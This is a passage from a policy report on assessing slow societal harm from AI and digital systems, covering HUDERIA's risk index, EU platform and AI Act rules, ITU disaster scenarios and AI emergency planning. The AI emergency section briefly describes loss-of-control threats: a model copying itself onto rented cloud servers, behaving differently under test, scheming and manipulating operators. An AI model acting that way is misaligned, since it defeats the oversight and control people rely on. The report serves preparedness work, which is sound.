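In the third stage, the agency works out how each harm could happen and revises its estimates. The Council asks assessors to consider exposure, meaning the share of a group that a system harms. Its example is the share of poor people harmed by a model that allocates public benefits. Assessors should also look for harms that build up when several systems operate together. For example, if a housing office's software treated a stopped benefit as a warning sign, a family whose benefit was stopped by mistake could lose its home as well as its income.

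The last stage is a mitigation plan with four options in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The agency could avoid most of the harm by letting the software flag cases but never stop a payment. If it kept automatic stops, it could mitigate the harm by continuing to pay people while they appealed. Restoration might mean finding a new home for an evicted family, and the agency would compensate people for losses that nobody can undo. It would then repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings changed, until it retired the system.

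HUDERIA is better suited to slow harm than the British risk matrix, because the Council tells assessors to look for widespread, long-lasting effects on institutions and society when they consider democracy and the rule of law. But each assessment covers only one system. A benefits agency may not know what software the housing office uses, and has no authority to change it.

### The risk index in the first proposal

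The Council adopted no formula for combining the four estimates. An earlier proposal had one. In 2021 the Alan Turing Institute submitted *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues), which combined a long questionnaire with a numerical index:

index = gravity + people affected + likelihood

Gravity runs from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one, such as a death. The score for people affected runs from 0.5 for up to 10,000 people to 2 for more than a million. Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5–6 is moderate, 6.5–7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

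The scores below are for four invented harms from the benefits system.

| Possible harm | Gravity | People affected | Likelihood | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing automated letters | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Payments wrongly stopped for several weeks | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Lasting discrimination against immigrants | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Death of a claimant who can't afford medicine | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

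All four get the same high-risk score, even though a death matters more than a confusing letter. The UN's criteria would rank the death first because it is the gravest harm and is irreversible.

The index has no separate score for reversibility. Its descriptions of gravity partly cover it by distinguishing temporary from enduring harm, but Leslie and colleagues left a full assessment to a later stage. This matters most for the stopped payments, whose harm can be reversed only for a while. A claimant who receives the money before the rent is due may be no worse off, but paying it after an eviction would not bring back the home.

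The score for people affected is also misleading because it is based on everyone the system affects, not on those who might suffer a particular harm. If only 300 claimants were ever in danger of dying, that row would still get 2 points. A system covering 50 million people would also get 2 points.

Adding the scores causes a further problem. Leslie and colleagues add them because they consider the categories roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the underlying quantity, and adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. But the steps differ greatly in size. An extra half-point for people affected represents about ten times as many people, so a full point represents about a hundred times as many. An extra point for likelihood moves a harm from "possible" to "likely", which might only double its chance. If so, the index gives doubling the chance of a harm the same weight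 as multiplying the number of people affected by about a hundred. Leslie and colleagues meant to give the number of people less weight, but probably few users would realize how much less.

They also made a mistake in one of their examples. They describe a serious, likely harm from a system affecting up to 10,000 people as "high risk", but its score of 5.5 (2 + 0.5 + 3) is only moderate on their scale.

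However, the index was meant to determine how much scrutiny a system needs, which it does fairly well, and not to rank harms permanently. Any score of 7 calls for a full assessment and close involvement of the people affected, which seems right for software that can cut off two million people's income. If a harm scores high but seems unlikely, the team has to confirm with experts and affected people that it is unlikely.

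Numbers also make it easier for outsiders to object. If the agency gave wrongful stops a likelihood of 1, a claimants' group could point to the agency's own error rate and ask for a 3. The proposal also had a rule for slow harm. If a system could affect more than 100,000 people over ten years or longer, and a harm to rights or democracy was at least "possible", the project should set up an oversight board that included representatives of those affected and carry out a full human rights assessment.

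The adopted version leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the project team, so an agency could pick whichever one makes its system look safest. The index would have made that harder. A sensible agency could use the index to decide whether a full assessment is necessary, and severity and reversibility to decide what to fix first.

### Trials and the treaty

In June 2025 the Council launched a training academy and an expert platform for HUDERIA, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment* (2025). The platform was to bring 20–25 technical experts to Strasbourg for two days to comment on how practical the method was, according to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*. The meeting was a discussion, not a trial on a working system, and the Council does not appear to have published the results.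 There is little evidence so far that the method prevents harm. The 2026 edition also lacked several planned resources, including detailed guidance on consulting people.

HUDERIA is voluntary. The Council of Europe developed it to accompany a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (eucrim). At least four more parties therefore have to ratify, including at least three member states, since the EU is not one.

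Even then, countries will have some freedom in how they deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's main principles and obligations directly to these companies. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

### What the largest platforms have to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act is a binding law on slow harm from platforms. Since 2023 it has required platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

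The act sets no threshold in deaths or euros. It lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical or mental well-being

Companies must examine how their recommendation systems, moderation and advertising contribute to these risks, and how people might manipulate the service with fake accounts. They must consider the severity and probability of the risks. The act's preamble suggests questions very close to the UN's: how many people a harm could affect, whether it might be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation.

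The first assessments became public in late November 2024, within days of the first round of Romania's presidential election. The companies had carried them out more than a year earlier, so the assessments were of little use to anyone trying to understand what was happening on TikTok that week.

Many companies scored each risk twice, once assuming no safeguards and once with their safeguards in place. The second score is only as reliable as the evidence that the safeguards work. In 2025, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the companies had concentrated on harmful posts by users, paid too little attention to the design of their services, and published little data on whether their safeguards worked. To check the second score, outsiders would need figures like Facebook's internal estimate in 2019 that it acted on about 2% of hate speech.

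Each platform must also hire an independent auditor every year. Auditors can check whether a company followed a process, but the act sets few fixed standards for judging the quality of an assessment. Some auditors tested companies partly against the companies' own definitions. A company could therefore pass much of its audit with an assessment that missed an important risk.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Digital Services Act. In December 2024 it opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly assessed and limited the risks to Romania's election. A year later it issued its first fine under the act, charging X €120 million for misleading account verification, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers. These breaches are much easier to prove than a failure to protect civic discourse. In January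 2026 the Commission also began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of its AI chatbot, Grok, before adding new features.

The decision on researchers' access may still help to protect elections, since outsiders can't measure a platform's effect on a vote without its data.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, which Uuk and colleagues explain as covering risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

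This definition has no figure for deaths or losses either. The act's preamble mentions major accidents, effects on democratic processes, discriminatory content and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Under its main numerical test, the act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

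The benefits software in this hypothetical example would probably fall under separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which require public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for systems of this kind.

Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

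Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The Code notes that this could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

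The final version requires a company to consider whether its model could create other risks to rights and democracy, but lets the company decide whether any of them is systemic. An earlier draft had put these risks on an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the act objected.

The Code's definition of harmful manipulation would cover a chatbot that gradually comes to favour one party if someone had planned the bias to influence voters. If the bias emerged by accident from the training data, the company could conclude that it was not a systemic risk, because there might be no strategy behind it. Voters would read the same slanted answers either way, so the Code would be stronger if companies had to assess any large, lasting political bias, whatever its cause.

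The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Do the assessments change anything?

Critics argue that duties like these produce documents instead of safer systems. The assessor usually works for the organisation that wants to use the system, and often chooses the method. The imagined benefits agency could complete every stage of HUDERIA, consult claimants about evictions, and then switch on the software unchanged.

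Defenders reply that a written assessment records what an organisation knew and when, and that a regulator can test it. Activists warned Facebook about Myanmar for years, but the company did not have to publish an assessment of those warnings or explain its response to a regulator. A duty to assess can also work quickly. In April 2024, without first submitting a risk assessment, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened an investigation and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok stopped them within days, and that August it promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

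The TikTok case is good evidence that assessments can matter, but it was unusually easy. TikTok had missed a clear deadline, and the Commission could order it to stop a specific feature. When elections become a little less fair each year, there is no similar deadline or feature for a regulator to act on, and no regulator enforces HUDERIA.

The critics are right that nobody should judge an assessment by how thorough it looks. The benefits agency could publish how many payments it wrongly stopped, how long it took on average to restore them, and how many people lost their homes in the meantime. If those figures were no better at the next review, claimants would have good reason to ask for the system to be switched off.

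## Plans for digital failures and AI emergencies

The European assessments are meant to catch harm before an organisation starts using a system. Some failures will happen anyway, including ones that nobody caused and no assessor looked for. The damage then depends on how soon somebody notices, and on whether that person has the authority to act and has practised doing so.

In May 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications networks, published *When digital systems fail* with UNDRR and the French university Sciences Po. The report concentrates on accidents and natural hazards instead of hacking. It describes three imagined disasters, in space, on land and under the sea. ITU presents the details as illustrations rather than forecasts.

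### A solar storm, hour by hour

In September 1859 a solar storm, a burst of energy and charged particles from the sun, gave telegraph operators electric shocks and set some of their offices on fire. The storm, known as the Carrington event, is the strongest on record. One of similar strength missed the Earth in 2012. ITU's first scenario is a storm of this strength hitting the Earth directly today.

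Forecasters see the storm coming 16 to 20 hours ahead. Three power companies reduce the load on their transformers, airlines begin to ground polar flights, and a large cloud provider suspends operations at high latitudes. Most organisations do nothing, because the people who receive the warning have never experienced such a storm or tested their systems against one.

Two hours after the storm arrives, satellite navigation is unreliable worldwide. Pilots switch to fixed procedures, which reduce air traffic to a fraction of normal, and emergency services lose the software that routes their vehicles. Banks also use satellite signals to record exactly when each payment was made. Without reliable times, the clearing systems can't determine which payment came first, so they reject the payments.

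Between hours four and eight, the storm drives electric currents through power grids and damages transformers in one region after another. Data centres start to run out of backup power, and some grids lose central control. A replacement transformer normally takes 12 to 18 months to make, and there is no strategic reserve.

From hour 12, organisations turn to manual procedures and find that they no longer work. Hospital staff who have only used electronic records can't find patients' information, and some bank branches have no cash. After 72 hours the storm itself hardly matters, but some places will wait months for electricity.

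ITU argues that organisations across the economy have lost manual skills because they scrapped old equipment and stopped rehearsing. Aviation is a partial exception, since some pilots train to fly without satellite navigation. The argument is plausible, though ITU does not measure how far these skills have declined. Maersk's staff took bookings on paper after the NotPetya cyberattack, but they still had working phones and Gmail. A hospital could cheaply test whether its staff can work manually by running one ward without computers for a shift.

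### Problems too small to set off an alarm

The second scenario is a six-day heatwave. Electricity demand reaches 97% of capacity, and the grid operator's attempts to balance the load cause power cuts of 8 to 12 minutes in some districts. Cooling data centres becomes difficult. No single problem is serious enough for its operator to raise a formal alert, so nobody declares an emergency or brings the operators together.

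On day three, mobile networks slow down, and a cloud provider moves its traffic to other countries, congesting their links too. Then a 14-minute power cut disables a data centre that hosts a national health system, and recovery takes 31 hours. Three hospitals have to coordinate by telephone, and emergency response times in the area rise by 34%. On day six, the authorities try to send a public warning, but mobile capacity in the city has fallen to 12% of normal and the main alert system is down.

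Sharing information would help even if every operator had a sensible threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose that the grid, the data centres, the mobile networks and the hospitals each have a stressful day once every 20 days. If these days were unrelated, all four would coincide only once in 160,000 days, or about 440 years. Someone who saw all four at once could therefore be fairly sure they had a common cause, although no single operator would have reason to raise an alarm.

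The undersea scenario is based on Tonga, where a volcanic eruption broke the only international cable in January 2022 and cut the country off for five weeks. In ITU's version, several cables at a major hub break at once. Satellites can carry about 8% of normal traffic, and demand overwhelms them within 90 minutes. The nearest repair ship is nine days away and needs permission to work in three countries' waters. Governments make competing claims on the satellite capacity, with no agreed rule for sharing it. The region relies on radio and paper for about three weeks.

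### Checking the spillover figures

ITU reports that up to 89% of digital disruptions from natural hazards come from spillover effects rather than the initial damage. The figure comes from a simulation, although ITU attributes it to studies of "observed outages". In *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood-induced service disruptions*, Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024) modelled how damage from 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries would have spread through networks such as power and transport.

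They found that cascading failure accounted for 64–89% of disruptions to basic services, so 89% is the top of a range. The services were not mainly digital. An earlier summary of the project, *Flood and Wind-Induced Basic Service Disruptions across the Globe* (Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks, 2023), lists five: telecommunications, power, healthcare, education and mobility. The project studied disruptions caused by floods and cyclones, but none of ITU's three scenarios starts with either.

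The range is also wide. If cascades cause 64% of the disruption, the total is about 2.8 times the direct damage to services, but if they cause 89%, it is about nine times. ITU also reports that up to ten times as many people may be affected as were exposed to the original event, which is another upper limit from the same simulation. The study is good evidence that planners who count only damaged equipment will underestimate a disaster, but it doesn't show how far the effects of a solar storm or an overheated data centre would spread.

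### What British auditors found

Two months before ITU's report, the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, published *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), which examined how well the government had prepared for the first scenario. The table compares ITU's six priorities with that report.

| ITU's priority | The auditors' findings in Britain |
|---|---|
| Map dependencies and model chain reactions | Officials know how a storm could cut power, but not how short losses of satellite navigation would affect transport |
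| Treat unintended digital failures as a core risk | Space weather has been on the risk register since 2011, but the government has set no target for resilience |
| Strengthen standards, manual fallbacks and joint planning | Only electricity and aviation are known to have specific procedures, apart from defence, which was not audited |
| Coordinate on space weather, cables, satellites and data centres | British forecasters are well regarded, but five of the nine satellites they mainly use are past their design life |
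| Help society absorb and recover from failures | Officials have not decided what households or businesses should do |
| Build trust and shared awareness | A 2024 exercise found no arrangements for alerting local emergency planners |

In 2023 the energy department, which was coordinating the work, asked other departments for summaries of their plans covering 14 sectors. It received six summaries, five of which described general emergency plans or plans for power cuts. Until 2025, the department had only one employee on this coordination, who spent half their time on it. The science department has since taken over, with two staff.

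Under the government's plan, the science department is supposed to ask the Cabinet Office to take charge in a severe storm, but the auditors thought this would probably happen only after the damage had begun or the time for precautions, such as closing airspace, had passed. Forecasters can accurately estimate a storm's strength only about half an hour before it arrives. Companies may also be reluctant to act early because shutting down equipment is expensive.

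The energy department ran three discussion exercises in 2024 and intended to follow them with realistic simulations. Officials suspended that programme in December 2024, partly because departments had not yet written the plans that the simulations would test. The National Audit Office recommended a new programme of exercises by September 2026 and a simulation with local responders within three years.

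A minister said in January 2026 that there were no specific plans for a storm on the scale of the one in 1859, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electricity and Telecommunications* (2026). General emergency plans probably cover some of the same damage, so this is not necessarily negligent. But the auditors saw no evidence that departments had checked whether their general plans would work. For example, a plan for ordinary storms may assume that officials will have several days' notice and a good idea of which regions will be hit.

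The British worst case is much milder than ITU's. Officials expect local power cuts of up to a day, or several months where transformers are damaged, and no disruption to the core financial system. They estimate the cost at about £9 billion, though the auditors call this uncertain. A solar storm in May 2024 reached the top of the international scale and did little harm, so the British estimate may be closer to the truth.

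The British government, however, considers a severe solar storm more likely than the estimates cited by ITU suggest. Those estimates range from under 2% to about 12% for a storm like that of 1859 in the next decade. The British register lists a 5–25% chance of a severe storm, also modelled on 1859, within five years. A 12% chance over ten years is about 6% over five, so the two ranges barely overlap.

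### Who would handle an AI emergency

Planning for AI emergencies is at a much earlier stage than planning for space weather, where officials have a forecasting centre and a scale of severity. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a powerful unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government would have to know who would detect this, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency had to stop it.

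If an AI system escaped human control, its developer would probably be the first to know, if anyone did. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, that detection depends mainly on companies' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They warn that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and the manipulation of human operators. These signs would be more useful if someone outside the company could also look for them.

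It is even less clear who would decide that an emergency had begun. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues found that no body in Britain is responsible for working out what the whole government would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker also asks who would speak to the public while false messages filled their feeds.

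China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines define severity levels and a four-phase response, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy website that has called for Australia to follow China's example. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* notes that Australia's National AI Plan also mentions preparing for AI incidents.

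The simplest way for an AI company to respond to an emergency caused by its model is to cut off access to it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that companies do this and call on outside experts whom they have vetted beforehand. Cutting off access works only while the company controls every copy, so it would not stop a model that has been stolen or that anybody can download. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US federal government's ability to respond to both of these dangers. Its scenarios include the theft of a model by a foreign actor and a released model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

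If an AI system had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be poor. The RAND researcher Vermeer considered specialised software that would hunt down a rogue AI, but judged it speculative and warned that people might lose control of that software too. Vermeer concluded that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, because one country acting alone at short notice would probably not do enough. Gruetzemacher (2026) found that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control.

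Laws in the EU, California and New York require companies to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws rely on the recipient being able to work out who or what is responsible, contain the problem and repair the damage. An official who receives a report within 72 hours but can't do any of these things learns of the incident sooner without being able to reduce the harm.

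*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, provides the best international comparison. It reviews public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had them for responding to incidents and recovering afterwards. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises.

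These figures may well overstate preparedness, because a published arrangement may not work. A similar review of space weather would probably have given Britain good scores for its strategy, its forecasting centre and its response framework. Most of the gaps appeared only when auditors asked to see the departments' plans.

### What governments and researchers have rehearsed

Several organisations run simulated AI crises. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and must recommend a response to a sudden crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company,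 then added signs of foreign interference.

Such exercises can show whether officials know whom to call and can agree under pressure. They don't test whether a cloud company could find and stop a particular program within an hour. A government could test that by hiding a harmless program in a data centre and timing the search.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out which capabilities governments should have, without first predicting which crisis will happen. They described 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. They also assembled 28 scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each capability and scenario pair, raters judge whether the capability would be useful, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

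So far the team has rated only 13 capabilities, each at most twice, and it calls the results illustrative. It judged that 12 of the 13 had to be prepared in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 capabilities at once, with no substitutes for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, it would have only about a 28% chance of having them all ready.

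Bringing institutions together was useful in the widest range of scenarios but decisive in only 4% of them. Containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32%, the highest share for any capability. Coordination is therefore a sensible place to start, but a government that developed only that capability might be unable to switch off an AI system in an emergency.

Coordination also takes few resources. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied governments. They cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, that found officials were still building such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

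### Avoid, defend and remedy

Most of these plans begin when something visibly goes wrong. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework that can also cover slow harm. It divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer creates an AI capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects.

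Most policy on advanced AI concentrates on the first two steps, for example by restricting who can use a model. This becomes harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more work on the last three steps. Society can avoid dangerous uses, defend against them so that they fail more often, and remedy the harm when they succeed.

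In one example of election manipulation, someone uses AI to make fake recordings of a candidate. The initial harm is that voters believe the recordings. The wider effects could include an unrepresentative result and a loss of trust in elections.

| Step | What it aims to reduce | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The number of fakes | Criminal penalties; checks that social media users are human |
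| Defend | The number of voters each fake deceives | Records of where genuine recordings came from; tools that detect fakes; public education |
| Remedy | The damage after voters are deceived | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |

Suppose a campaign would produce 100 fakes and each would deceive 1,000 voters, or 100,000 in total. If penalties halve the number of fakes, and labels and detection tools halve the number of people each one deceives, 25,000 voters are deceived. If a quick public investigation corrects 60% of them before they vote, 10,000 remain. Together the three measures prevent 90% of the harm, although each alone would prevent only 50% to 60%.

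Even so, 10,000 votes could decide a close election. In the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. Bernardi and colleagues accept that a government might have to rerun an election in extreme circumstances, but only if there is strong evidence of manipulation.

Faked recordings also do slower harm by eroding trust. If people think they can't tell real recordings from fake ones, a politician can dismiss genuine evidence of wrongdoing as a fabrication, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". Trust could fall from one election to the next even if no fake ever changed a result. Public education about fakes might make this worse by teaching voters to doubt everything. Anyone who runs a course on spotting fakes should test whether people become better at telling real from fake, and not just more suspicious.

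Bernardi and colleagues recommend a cycle in which society assesses the risks, chooses responses, carries them out and measures whether they worked. Because it runs continuously, it doesn't need a dramatic event to start it. For example, an election authority could measure each year how many voters believe known fakes and how many reject genuine recordings.

In another example, AI takes over more and more important decisions, which is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and Douglas describe. The proposed defences include human oversight and rigorous audits. A possible remedy is to remove harmful AI systems from important roles, but this would work only if somebody still had the power to remove them. Society may also act too slowly, as it did with smoking, when it took decades to respond after the dangers were widely understood.

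### International plans

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform in 2021. A 2023 policy brief described it as a set of agreed procedures, rather than a permanent institution, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others during a major global shock, such as large-scale disruption in cyberspace or a major event in outer space. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, member states only asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to such shocks within its existing authority.

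The platform could have helped in ITU's cable scenario, where governments compete for satellite capacity and nobody is responsible for dividing it up. The platform would have no power over the private companies that own the cables and satellites, but it could bring those companies and the affected governments into the same meeting on the first day.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, which could help countries agree on what the dangers are, but it does not respond to emergencies. The World Internet Conference notes that the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and that Geneva hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair of an accompanying meeting called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis-management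 mechanisms.

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

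Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would be very fast for a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's AI treaty still lacked the ratifications it needed two years after it opened for signature. A non-binding framework could be ready in time, particularly if it began with incident alerts.

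### Emergency powers, cost and enforcement

A government that can shut down data centres or networks in an emergency may be tempted to use that power against its opponents. A claimed AI emergency would be a convenient excuse, because the public can't easily check what is happening inside a data centre. Supporters of emergency planning can reply that governments already have broad emergency powers and would use those if nothing better existed. A law passed in advance could limit each shutdown order to particular machines, make it expire within days and require a judge to review it.

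These safeguards would be weak in a country whose courts do not restrain the government. But most of the preparation doesn't require new powers. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that put no burden on third parties in their pilot, bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries still ranked at or near the top. Governments can start with these measures while legislators debate shutdown orders, but they can't leave that debate unresolved indefinitely, because the team often found containment to be decisive.

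Another objection is cost. British departments blamed a lack of resources and competing priorities for their missing space weather plans, and they have many other risks to prepare for. Still, preparation can be cheap compared with the damage. Britain's forecasting centre costs about £6.7 million a year, or £33.5 million over five years. If a £9 billion storm has a 5% chance of happening in that time, the expected loss is £450 million, and the centre covers its cost if its warnings prevent about 7% of the damage. If the chance is only 1%, the warnings have to prevent about 37%.

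Space weather forecasts prevent damage only if people act on them, so they will be more useful once other sectors have response procedures like those in electricity and aviation. Writing these procedures should cost far less than the roughly £300 million Britain has committed to a new European space weather satellite. Nobody can confidently estimate the value of preparing for AI emergencies, but a named lead agency and an up-to-date list of contacts would be worthwhile at almost any plausible level of risk.

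Nobody can enforce the Paris Call, as its critics point out. This matters most for promises that put a company at a disadvantage. A developer that delayed a model for more testing could lose customers to Google or Meta, which made no such promise. Companies have more reason to keep a promise to share alerts, because each gives up relatively little and learns about dangers that might affect its own systems. A company might still hide an embarrassing incident, so reporting laws with fines remain useful.

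The signatories could test their alerts without waiting for a treaty or a disaster. One company could report a fictional break-in late on a Friday night, and the others could time how long the report takes to reach an official with the authority to act in each of the six countries.
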